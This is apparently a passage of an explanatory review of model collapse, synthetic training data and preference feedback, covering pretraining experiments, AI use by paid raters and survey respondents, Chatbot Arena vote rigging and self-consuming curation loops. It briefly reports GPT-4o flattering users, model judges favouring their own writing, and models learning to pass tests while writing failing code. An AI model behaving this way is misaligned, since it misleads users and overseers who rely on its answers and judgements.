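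Fresh data remove old errors, but each generation makes new ones. Khelifa and colleagues proved that if these new errors don't shrink over time, the models never converge to the true distribution. If every generation added the same error, the formula would give a total of about 1.3 times that error with 50% fresh data and 5.3 times with 10%. These totals are only a rough guide, because the formula's proof requires errors that shrink over the generations.

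The theory covers only models that make small errors in each generation. In a test on simulated data with 10% fresh samples, the output became more spread out from one generation to the next, whereas in the surnames and bell-curve examples it became narrower. Model collapse therefore doesn't always reduce variety.

### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as an increase in error on real data, whether catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. A fourth defines it as a worse scaling law. The other four concern the model's output, and define collapse as losing nearly all variety, losing or merging whole categories of data, losing rare cases, or producing things that real data would never contain.

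The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not another. In the accumulate set-up, error rises by up to 64% and then levels off, which is collapse if any increase counts but not if error has to grow without limit. When an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then stopped rising, the team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

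Even the bell-curve example depends on such details. With the n − 1 correction, the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the curve's centre drifts away from the true average, not because the tails are lost. Without the correction, which means dividing by n, the curve narrows so quickly that the expected squared drift never exceeds the original variance. The example therefore meets the definition of unlimited error only with the correction, although variety disappears either way.

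Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, above all that developers throw away old data. They still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. Two of them, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they were not neutral in the dispute. But *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), by other researchers, also notes that the field has no general definition of model collapse.

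### Which assumptions match the web

The web is closer to the "accumulate" scenario than to the "replace" scenario. Old pages disappear, perhaps a fifth of English ones each year, but archives keep copies that developers can reuse. People also keep writing new pages, which makes the web more favourable than the accumulate set-up in linear regression. By Graphite's figures, about half of new English articles are mostly AI-generated, which is close to the point where improvement slows in Amin and colleagues' example. That threshold comes from a very simple model and shouldn't be read as a limit for the web.

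Strong model collapse depends on AI text having a lasting bias. Better models make fewer factual mistakes, so part of the difference between AI and human text should shrink, as it does in the accumulate set-up. But companies train chatbots to write in a particular style and generate text with settings that favour likely words. Those differences could persist however good the models become, and would then set a floor on the error of models trained on that text.

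Most of the theory also follows a single line of models, each learning from the one before, whereas many models contribute to the web. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little research has examined the long-term effects of models learning from one another. Simple arithmetic suggests that variety could help. If ten models contribute equally and their biases are unrelated, the biases partly cancel, and the floor in Dohmatob and colleagues' regression falls to a tenth of its value on average, but it doesn't fall if all ten have the same bias. Chatbots probably share many biases, since they learn from overlapping text and their developers want similar behaviour.

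People also choose what to post, whereas in these theories each model's output goes straight into the next training set. Someone who discards a chatbot's wrong answers and posts the right one adds information the model lacked, and developers can do something similar by checking synthetic data before training on it. But selection can also make rare content rarer if people mostly post whatever is likely to be popular.

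The theories also leave out what people put into their prompts. A roofing contractor who has a chatbot write a web page supplies the firm's address, services and prices. The page may read like typical chatbot prose, but it contains facts that no earlier model could have generated.

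## Model collapse in language-model training

Many developers deliberately add synthetic text to their pretraining corpora, and experiments suggest that this often improves the models. This is consistent with the theory of model collapse, because most of its predictions concern models trained on earlier models' output over many generations, whereas the largest experiments with language models cover a single generation.

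### Mixing web text with rewritten text

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, each on up to 200 billion tokens. Their web text came from Common Crawl, without quality filtering. A language model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages, either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web.

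Kang and colleagues judged each model by its loss on English text from other sources. The loss is low when a model gives a high probability to the words that come next. The table compares billion-parameter models trained on each dataset with those trained on web text alone.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No clear advantage |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster, at larger data budgets |
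| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

At a speed-up of five, training on 20 billion tokens of the mixture is as effective as training on 100 billion tokens of web text. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small models with little data, and rose with scale.

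Kang and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to their results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. "Strong Model Collapse" predicts that adding biased synthetic data raises E. In these estimates, E was lower for mixtures than for web text alone, and lowest for the mixture with one third Wikipedia-style text.

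The theorem assumes the real training data follow the same rule as the test data. Unfiltered web pages don't match the test text perfectly, so cleaner writing could lower the floor even if it adds some bias. Vocabulary doesn't explain the gain, because the test text's word frequencies were closer to Common Crawl's than to the synthetic data's. The estimates of E also extrapolate far beyond the models the team trained.

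Kang and colleagues conclude that textbook-style data showed patterns that collapse theory predicts, while rewritten pages did not. The evidence on textbook-style data is mixed, because making it one-third of the training data eventually helped. Dohmatob and colleagues had earlier reported harm from as little as 1% synthetic data, but their model had only 124 million parameters and was trained on simple stories.

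Kang and colleagues trained models on another model's output but didn't train further models on what those produced, so their experiment can't show whether errors would build up from one model to the next. They also measured loss rather than performance on tests of knowledge or reasoning.

### Training on synthetic text alone

Some developers train models without ordinary web text. *It's All Training* (2026), by the AI company Pleias and university researchers, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

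The process starts by splitting the articles into passages. One model writes about 100 questions or requests for each passage, following instructions that vary their difficulty, style and language. A second model receives a question, its source passage and a related passage, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that the trained model doesn't learn to answer everything confidently.

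The team then trained three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text. One was trained on SYNTH, one on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia, and one on slightly more than one pass through a collection of educational PDFs. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

Part of this lead may exist because SYNTH consists largely of questions, reasoning and answers, so its model was trained on test-like tasks throughout. The other two models couldn't give valid multiple-choice answers until the team trained them further on conversations and test questions, which increased their total computation by only about 0.2%.

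Neither rival corpus was a broad web crawl. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which is similar in size to the SYNTH model and trained on over 200 times as many tokens, beat it by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on open-ended ones. The SYNTH models lagged substantially on tests that reward broad web knowledge.

The choice of Wikipedia articles behind SYNTH largely determined the knowledge of a larger SYNTH model. When the team asked it about subjects from those articles, it declined to answer for 20% of them, and 82% of its checkable claims were correct. For Wikipedia subjects outside those articles, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of its checkable claims were correct. On these outside subjects, a comparable web-trained model declined 7% of the time, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct.

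### Why human sources break the closed loop

In the earlier surname example, a name that one model left out could never return. If somebody instead gives every new model the original list and asks it to write a sentence about each name, a rare name appears as reliably as a common one, whatever the previous model wrote.

SYNTH works in a similar way. Each passage yields about the same number of questions, and the answering model is given the passage instead of relying on memory. Most of the facts come from Wikipedia's editors, while the models supply the questions, wording and reasoning. Kang and colleagues' rewritten pages have the same advantage, but their textbooks mostly don't, because the generator received a topic and had to supply the content itself.

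This grounding protects only the information in the human passages. The generating models can still misstate a passage or add a false detail, and the next model still learns their stylistic patterns. The protection would also weaken if editors filled the source articles with unchecked AI text.

### Which synthetic text helps

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of rewriting web pages. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM, the best of the ordinary web corpora they tried, gave an average score of 13.8. The table gives the scores for pages that a small language model had rewritten in four formats.

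| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Mixing in original web text improved results for every format, mainly by restoring performance on tests of common sense and everyday language. Even then, these formats did worse than DCLM on two such tests.

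This study also helps address the concern that rewriting may have helped in Kang and colleagues' study only because their web text was unfiltered. Niklaus and colleagues started from carefully filtered pages that scored 11.8, and replacing half of that text with Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the score to 13.1. DCLM still did better without any rewriting, so good filtering can achieve much of the same gain.

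The best share of synthetic text was 60 to 80% in this study and about 30% in the other. The choice of measure may explain much of the gap. Tables and question-and-answer pages resemble benchmark tasks, and Niklaus and colleagues warn that this resemblance can raise scores without making the text better in general.

They also tested an earlier release of SYNTH, which scored only 10.0. This doesn't refute the SYNTH team's reported lead, because the release, the tests and the amount of training all differed. But it shows that a synthetic corpus can look excellent or poor depending on what it is compared with.

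Using a larger model to generate training text seldom helped. Text from a 27-billion-parameter model gave slightly worse results than text from a 1-billion-parameter model, and Kang and colleagues likewise found no benefit from a 70-billion-parameter generator over an 8-billion-parameter one. Variety seems to have mattered more. When the small model Qwen 3 wrote 10,000 maths problems, 7,619 began the same way, while the outputs of SmolLM2, another small model, had 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, only 68% of SmolLM2's problems came with complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen 3's, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Niklaus and colleagues call Qwen 3's repetitiveness "template collapse", a loss of variety that appears within a single generation.

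Rewriting has also worked at a larger scale. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), at the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Training on a corpus built with rewritten text and new filters raised scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 5.6 points over training on DCLM. Because the experiment changed both the text and the filters, rewriting alone may not explain the whole gain.

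### Checking synthetic data

A developer can also improve synthetic data by throwing away the bad examples. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when this should help in a simple case with two possible labels. The correct labels outnumber the wrong ones after checking if

p × ψ < (1 − p) × φ

where p is the share of generated labels that are wrong, ψ is the chance that the checker keeps a wrong label, and φ is the chance that it keeps a correct one. With unlimited data, a model trained on the surviving labels becomes perfectly accurate if the condition holds, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if wrong labels are in the majority.

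Suppose 60 of 100 generated labels are wrong, and a checker keeps every correct label but only half of the wrong ones. That leaves 40 correct labels and 30 wrong ones, so even an imperfect checker can be enough to make most of the labels correct. But the checker has to add information about which labels are right, because discarding labels at random would leave the proportions unchanged.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a task with known answers. They trained a model on 200,000 correct examples to compute eigenvalues, which are numbers derived from a matrix. Its answer was within 1% of the correct one for about 20% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time, but the candidate it rated most likely was that accurate only 19% of the time. The model's ratings often failed to pick out a good answer when there was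 one among the candidates.

The team then had this model label 10 million new matrices and trained another model on the results. With unchecked labels, the new model did worse than its predecessor, even though it had 50 times as many examples. When a checker kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled. Developers can similarly filter generated code by running tests, and generated maths solutions by comparing the results with known answers.

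Reliable checkers are harder to find for ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues trained the language model Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all of the articles. Keeping the summaries that best matched the human ones worked very well, but this method needs a human summary for every article. Using a stronger model, Llama 3, to select the summaries worked no better than selecting them at random.

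Oddly, Llama 2 did improve when trained on the summaries it rated most predictable. Feng and colleagues suggest that these examples were easier to learn from, and point out that the training data also included new human-written articles. The improvement therefore didn't come from a closed loop, even though the model was selecting from its own output.

### Training over several generations

Experiments that repeat the loop find more damage, mostly in small models. Myakala and colleagues cite work in which code models got worse as they trained on their own output, and other work in which language models stayed fluent but became less factually accurate. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) cites research by Guo and colleagues in which vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning all became less varied over the generations.

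Proskurina and colleagues studied whether repeatedly training a model on its own output strengthens stereotypes. They further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about 500 million parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. In each later round, the model generated new biographies and trained on them in place of the previous round's synthetic text. In one version, it continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so about 52% of the training text was model-written. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples.

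To measure bias, the team asked the model to choose between two professions for each of a separate set of human-written biographies. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and combined the differences:

bias gap = √(average of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²)

The gap was 13.2 percentage points after the first round of training, which used only human text. After five rounds on continued biographies, it had risen to 19.4 points. For example, the model was at first about 9 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and by the end it was 43 points better.

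The gap did not grow when the model trained repeatedly on the human biographies. The table compares the versions after the same amount of training, one round on human text followed by four more rounds.

| Text in the later rounds | Human-written share | Bias gap | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 100% | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| Human openings that the model continued | About 48% | 20.4 | 33.8 |
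| Biographies wholly written by the model | 0% | 13.9 | 26.9 |

All three versions started with a score of 42.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The score fell nearly as much when the model trained only on human text as when it trained on the continued biographies, so repeated training on a narrow subject probably caused most of that loss. Training on the wholly synthetic biographies lowered the score much further, to nearly the 25% that guessing would achieve.

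The bias gap in the wholly synthetic version rose to 18.8 and then fell. The fall isn't necessarily an improvement, because the model was also getting worse at recognising professions.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias can grow before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first synthetic round supports this, since the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while the MMLU score hardly changed. They also note that perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text. That text became increasingly predictable, so lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean the model improved.

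The experiment used one small model, one kind of text and one kind of bias, and the gap moved up and down between rounds. It is good evidence that this loop can amplify a stereotype even when about half of the text is human-written, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a model trained on a varied corpus.

### Unlabelled AI text from the web

The AI text in a web crawl differs from the synthetic data in most of these experiments. A developer who designs a synthetic corpus knows which documents a model wrote, can choose the sources and the share of synthetic text, and can discard failures. The developer usually doesn't know which model wrote an AI-written page collected by a crawler or what instructions it was given, and the page's facts may be unchecked. The 30% synthetic share that worked well for Kang and colleagues is therefore not a safe limit for AI text on the web.

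The most direct test would compare models trained on web text from before and after ChatGPT's release. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They counted phrases typical of ChatGPT in successive web crawls and found that the phrases' frequency stayed roughly constant until spring 2023, then rose steeply. In fairly small training runs, the newer crawls did not seem to harm models drastically and may even have improved them. Penedo and colleagues caution that much larger runs could turn out differently.

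That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI text. A 2024 crawl also covers different events and websites than a 2021 crawl, and the crawler may have changed. Any of these differences could hide harm caused by AI text or be mistaken for it.

Researchers now have better material for such a test. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on FineWeb text in chronological order. In *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026), Su, Wu and colleagues used eight models from this project, each with 4 billion parameters and associated with a crawl year from 2017 to 2024, to study how the models' grasp of benchmark questions varied from year to year. They did not study how AI text affected the models.

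To isolate the effect, researchers could train identical models on two versions of one recent crawl, one unchanged and the other with its AI pages replaced by human pages on the same subjects from the same period. None of the crawl comparisons described here did this. The result would still depend on a detector to sort the pages, and it would be difficult to replace a whole class of pages without changing anything else.

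### What progress at the frontier implies

The most capable language models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, while AI text spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it reached about a quarter of web pages with enough text to test. The models' progress is good evidence against an imminent, general collapse, because developers should have run into serious trouble by now if a modest amount of AI text quickly ruined any model that learned from the web.

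Rising benchmark scores are weak evidence that AI text does no harm. Developers also used more computing power, better training methods and synthetic data of their own, and the scores reflect all of these changes. Suppose the other changes would have raised a score by 10 points and AI text from the web lowered it by 2. Developers would see a gain of 8 points and might never notice the loss. New models also learn from web text that is already some months old, so they haven't trained on the web as it is today.

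Average scores are especially poor at revealing the loss of rare knowledge. If 1% of a benchmark's questions concern obscure facts and a model forgets a fifth of those facts, its score falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Even that drop could disappear if the model searches the web while answering. A loss of stylistic variety is just as easy to miss, because a thousand essays that sound alike could all pass a test that only marks answers right or wrong.

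Small languages may be more vulnerable than English. Suppose English has a billion human-written pages, another language has 100,000, and somebody adds 100,000 AI-written pages to each. The AI pages would make up 0.01% of the English pages but half of those in the other language. The experiments offer little guidance on small languages, because Kang and colleagues measured loss on English text, Niklaus and colleagues used English benchmarks, and only about 20% of SYNTH is in languages other than English, mostly a handful of European ones. A model could therefore keep improving on English benchmarks while getting worse at Icelandic.

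## Human feedback and preference data

A language model learns from web text what people write, but not which of two answers they would prefer. Developers therefore train the model further on preference data, which may come partly from models.

### From choices to a reward model

A developer has the model write two answers, A and B, to the same question, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and returns a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

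P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that people choose A half the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If people choose A 80% of the time, the learned gap between the scores is

r_A − r_B = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the way it wrote before. In theory, the best compromise is

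new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model used to write A and B equally often, a gap of 1.39 makes it write A 80% of the time when β is 1, and 99.6% of the time when β is 0.25. With a weak penalty, the model almost stops writing an answer that a fifth of people prefer.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose 30% of the labels come from raters who click without reading, so their labels are coin flips. The share of labels that favour A then falls from 80% to 71% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5), and the learned gap falls from 1.39 to about 0.90. The developer needs about twice as many labels to measure this smaller gap with the same percentage error. But random labels move each result towards 50% and never past it, so with enough labels the reward model still ranks the answers correctly.

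If the 30% instead come from raters who paste the question into a chatbot, and the chatbot prefers A only 20% of the time, the share that favours A is 62% and the gap is about 0.49. A still wins, but it could lose if the human preference were weaker. If people prefer A 60% of the time, coin flips reduce its share to 57%, while the chatbot's labels reduce it to 48%. With 100 labels, A might still win by luck. With 10,000, B wins almost every time, so collecting more labels makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

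Shared errors can also get past quality checks. If three raters each judge 80% of pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three ask the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Yet the three will agree on every pair, while two independent raters would agree on only 68%. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with their colleagues may therefore drop the honest ones.

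Amin and colleagues used this difference to prevent the lasting mistakes that can occur when most new labels come from the previous model. In one of their methods, the developer occasionally releases a model that answers at random, then learns only from the labels collected just afterwards. If 75% of those labels come from the random model and the rest are correct, 62.5% of all the labels are correct, because half of the random ones are right by chance. An ordinary model might have given more correct labels, but the random model's errors have no pattern, so the developer can find the right answer with enough labels. The proof shows that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number, although companies are unlikely to release a useless model for this purpose.

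### Paid raters who use AI

The first measurements came from writing tasks. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke data and a synthetic-text detector to estimate that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found that language models had written about a third of the summaries submitted by 168 workers on Prolific, another recruitment platform. In a follow-up experiment with 720 people, asking workers directly not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers who had left strong evidence of AI use, such as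 an impossibly fast answer, only 11 admitted it.

The AI summaries also kept more of the important keywords, about 40% compared with 31% for human ones, so a quality check could have favoured them. But the AI summaries were much more like one another, as one would expect if many workers rely on a few similar models.

These figures are old, and summarising is a task where AI saves a lot of work. Choosing between two answers takes only a click, but reading two long answers carefully takes time, and many rating jobs also ask for written comments.

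More recent evidence from rating work itself is anecdotal. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who work on OpenAI's models, some of whom rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. Two of them said that employers had dismissed people for using AI, and one of these said it happened "all the time". The projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, so even the "tons" of dismissals this contractor described could affect only a small share of them. An internal document instructs the people who check this work not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue.

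Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices have the same effect as the coin flips in the first example. Deliberately picking the worst answer is more harmful, because a rater who shares most people's taste and then picks the opposite will choose A only 20% of the time, like the chatbot in the second example. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably right as long as few of them do the same.

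Raters can also pick up chatbots' habits without consulting a chatbot. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, call such indirect effects "spillover" and cite evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT came out. If familiarity also changes which answers people like, preference data will drift towards chatbot style even when every rater is honest. No fraud check could detect this drift, and whether it should count as an error is unclear.

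### Survey respondents

Survey companies recruit participants much as other companies recruit raters, and researchers have studied AI use more closely in surveys than in rating work. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but at least one answer seemed to be written by AI, since it included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

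Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes whole surveys without a human participant. It answers as a person with a given age, education and income, and uses its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots.

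A few fake respondents can change a close result. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 of them would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, so a lead of one percentage point was only 16 people. A few fake responses can also change the result in preference data when people find two answers almost equally good.

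The experiment can't establish how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that completing one survey is much easier than running an account that a platform has monitored for months. They also object that Westwood withheld the program's code, which prevents others from testing the claims. One of them is a Prolific employee and another is a former adviser to the company. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply.

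According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study that Prolific funded flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while chatbots' responses to the same survey did not, so old-fashioned scripted bots probably produced most of them. The study used Prolific's own detector, which outside researchers can't examine, and it recruited only people with high approval ratings.

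In an independent comparison, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI programs and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that separated the two groups well. The best of these examined how respondents typed. The table gives the share of respondents who failed the typing test and the share who failed at least one of the five.

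| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The platform clearly matters greatly, although each sample had only 76 to 205 respondents. Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the rate among people tested in person. The other figures do not directly measure how many respondents were AI programs, because people at home may paste in or look up answers, which is hard to do under supervision.

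The suspicious responses also changed one of Zhang and colleagues' results. Respondents on Mechanical Turk rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did. Once the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the remaining difference was no longer significant.

The tests could have missed better programs. An expert who knew all the tests built a program that always passed them, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Nobody would use it to earn money, but someone who wanted to change the survey's result might accept the loss, since 52 such responses would cost about $320. That person would also need accounts that the platform trusts and invites to the survey.

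Even specialists find it hard to tell whether bots or people produced bad survey responses. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* warned that bots might have entered one of its data sets from Prolific, but the research team later conceded that the signs it had relied on were insufficient. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Leib Litman of CloudResearch, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who filled in surveys for money. Their answers may be closer to random noise than to the shared errors of a chatbot.

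### Votes from the public

Some preference data come from volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a single score for each model, then ranks the models by score. A high rank is good advertising, and developers can also train on this kind of data.

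*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested how easily false votes could change the ranking. The researchers used a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to avoid contaminating the real site. They found that a few hundred additional votes could raise a model's rank.

An average model in this collection had only about 26,000 comparisons. If it had won half of them, just 300 extra wins would raise its win rate to 50.6%, enough to overtake a rival that was barely ahead. The same 300 votes would hardly affect a reward model trained on the whole collection, because they would make up less than 0.02% of the data.

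The simulation did not have to get past all the real site's defences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists several, including bot protection and limits on votes from one internet address. It also warns that manipulation could be easier because the site told developers when testing of their models began and under which aliases. The paper did not investigate whether anybody had exploited this.

Chatbot companies collect a simpler kind of vote when users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. These clicks come from people with real questions, but only from those who bother to click, and a user who likes an answer may not know that it is wrong. Like engagement logs, genuine clicks can therefore teach a model the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company later said that it had added a reward signal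 based on these buttons, which probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

When people ask a chatbot instead of a question-and-answer site, they leave no public question for others to answer and vote on. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Judging by votes, they found no significant change in the quality of the remaining posts.

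Old votes remain available, but they can't show which answer is best for software released last year. Some of the lost exchanges have moved into private chats, where only the chatbot's developer can learn from them. Public votes, by contrast, can help anyone who builds a corpus. DCLM's quality classifier, for example, learned partly from popular Reddit posts.

### Posting as a hidden preference signal

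Someone who asks an image generator for several pictures and posts the one they like best expresses a preference, although nobody records it as one. A crawler may later collect the posted picture without the rejected ones, and a developer may use it to train the next generator.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved that repeating this process acts like training against a reward model, even though the developer never sees a comparison. Take a generator that produces pictures in two styles, A and B. Each user generates two pictures and posts one. When the styles differ, users pick A 80% of the time. If p is A's share of the generator's output, its share of the posted pictures is

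p² + 2 × p × (1 − p) × 0.8

The first term covers users who got two pictures in style A, and the second those who got one in each style. If every new generator reproduces the mix of styles in the posted pictures, A's share rises from 50% to 65% after one round, 79% after two and 98% after five. Style B nearly vanishes, although users who get one of each still choose B a fifth of the time.

The process is faster when each user chooses from many pictures. In the limit of many pictures, each round multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(r_A − r_B), which is 4 in this example. After t rounds, the generator has changed as much as it would in one round of training against the reward model with β = 1/t, where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. Each additional round therefore has the same effect as weakening that penalty.

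Fresh or archived human pictures slow this down. A's share would settle at about 64% if half of each training set came from a fixed collection with equal numbers of both styles, and at about 92% if only a tenth did.

The example assumes that people's tastes never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie et al., 2026) studies what happens when people come to like what they often see. With no outside data, one output eventually takes over completely, and which one depends on which had the advantage at the start. A style could thus win through an early lead rather than lasting appeal. When each round of training includes enough outside data, the process always ends in the same place, wherever it started. A developer who chooses that data therefore has considerable influence over what people end up liking.

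People can also select outputs in bad faith. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested this with small pictures in ten categories and an invented preference for some categories, above all aeroplanes. With honest selection, the generator produced more and more aeroplanes. Hostile selection disrupted this trend, and adding a limited amount of real data did not restore it. The real data pulled the generator back towards the original mix of pictures rather than the preferred one.

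Repetition can also magnify a small bias. In the earlier example, people preferred A 60% of the time, but labels from a biased chatbot reduced that share to 48%. A reward model trained once on those labels would rate the two answers almost equally. If people chose A at the same 48% rate when deciding which pictures to post, its share would shrink slightly in every round until it eventually disappeared.

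It is uncertain how much of this happens on the real web. People post pictures they like, but they also post ones they expect to attract attention or find funny because something went wrong. A spammer who uploads every output passes on no preference, while one who keeps only the versions with the most clicks passes on whatever the platform's feed rewards. Developers also filter what they collect, and they don't train each model only on pictures made by the previous one.

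### Feedback from AI models

Developers also use AI feedback on purpose. They give a model two answers and some written principles, ask it which answer is better, and train a reward model on its choices. This is cheap, and the developer knows which labels came from which model, unlike when a rater secretly asks a chatbot.

Errors in preference labels are easier to find when the developer knows that a model produced them. The developer can swap the order of the answers to see whether the model's choice changes, or have people label some of the same pairs. If people prefer A in 80% of a certain kind of pair and the model prefers it in 20%, a sample of 100 pairs is enough to show the difference. The developer can then correct the principles the model uses to label, switch to another model or leave such pairs to people. If 30% of supposedly human labels come from a chatbot and the developer doesn't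 know which ones, a similar check needs a second group of raters the developer can trust.

A language model used to label preference data may favour its own writing. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that language models such as GPT-4 tended to score their own summaries higher than those of other models and people, even when human judges considered the summaries equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. Training that improved this recognition also strengthened the preference, which suggests that the recognition may cause the preference.

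Other evidence is mixed. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* found that model judges favoured search results ranked by language models, but that a model did not grade AI rewrites above human originals. A model judge may therefore assess relevance in the same way as another model without preferring text because AI wrote it.

When a model gives its own answer a high score, the model may be biased or the answer may be better. To tell which, researchers need human judgements or a known correct answer. A judge from a different company's model family may help, but models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes, so agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people.

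### Feedback that is hard to fake

Developers filter synthetic code and maths using tests and known answers, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, so false votes can't change the results. But these checks cover only what developers thought of, so a model that learns to pass the tests may write code that fails on other cases. Developers also can't use such checks to judge whether an explanation was clear or a condolence letter was kind.

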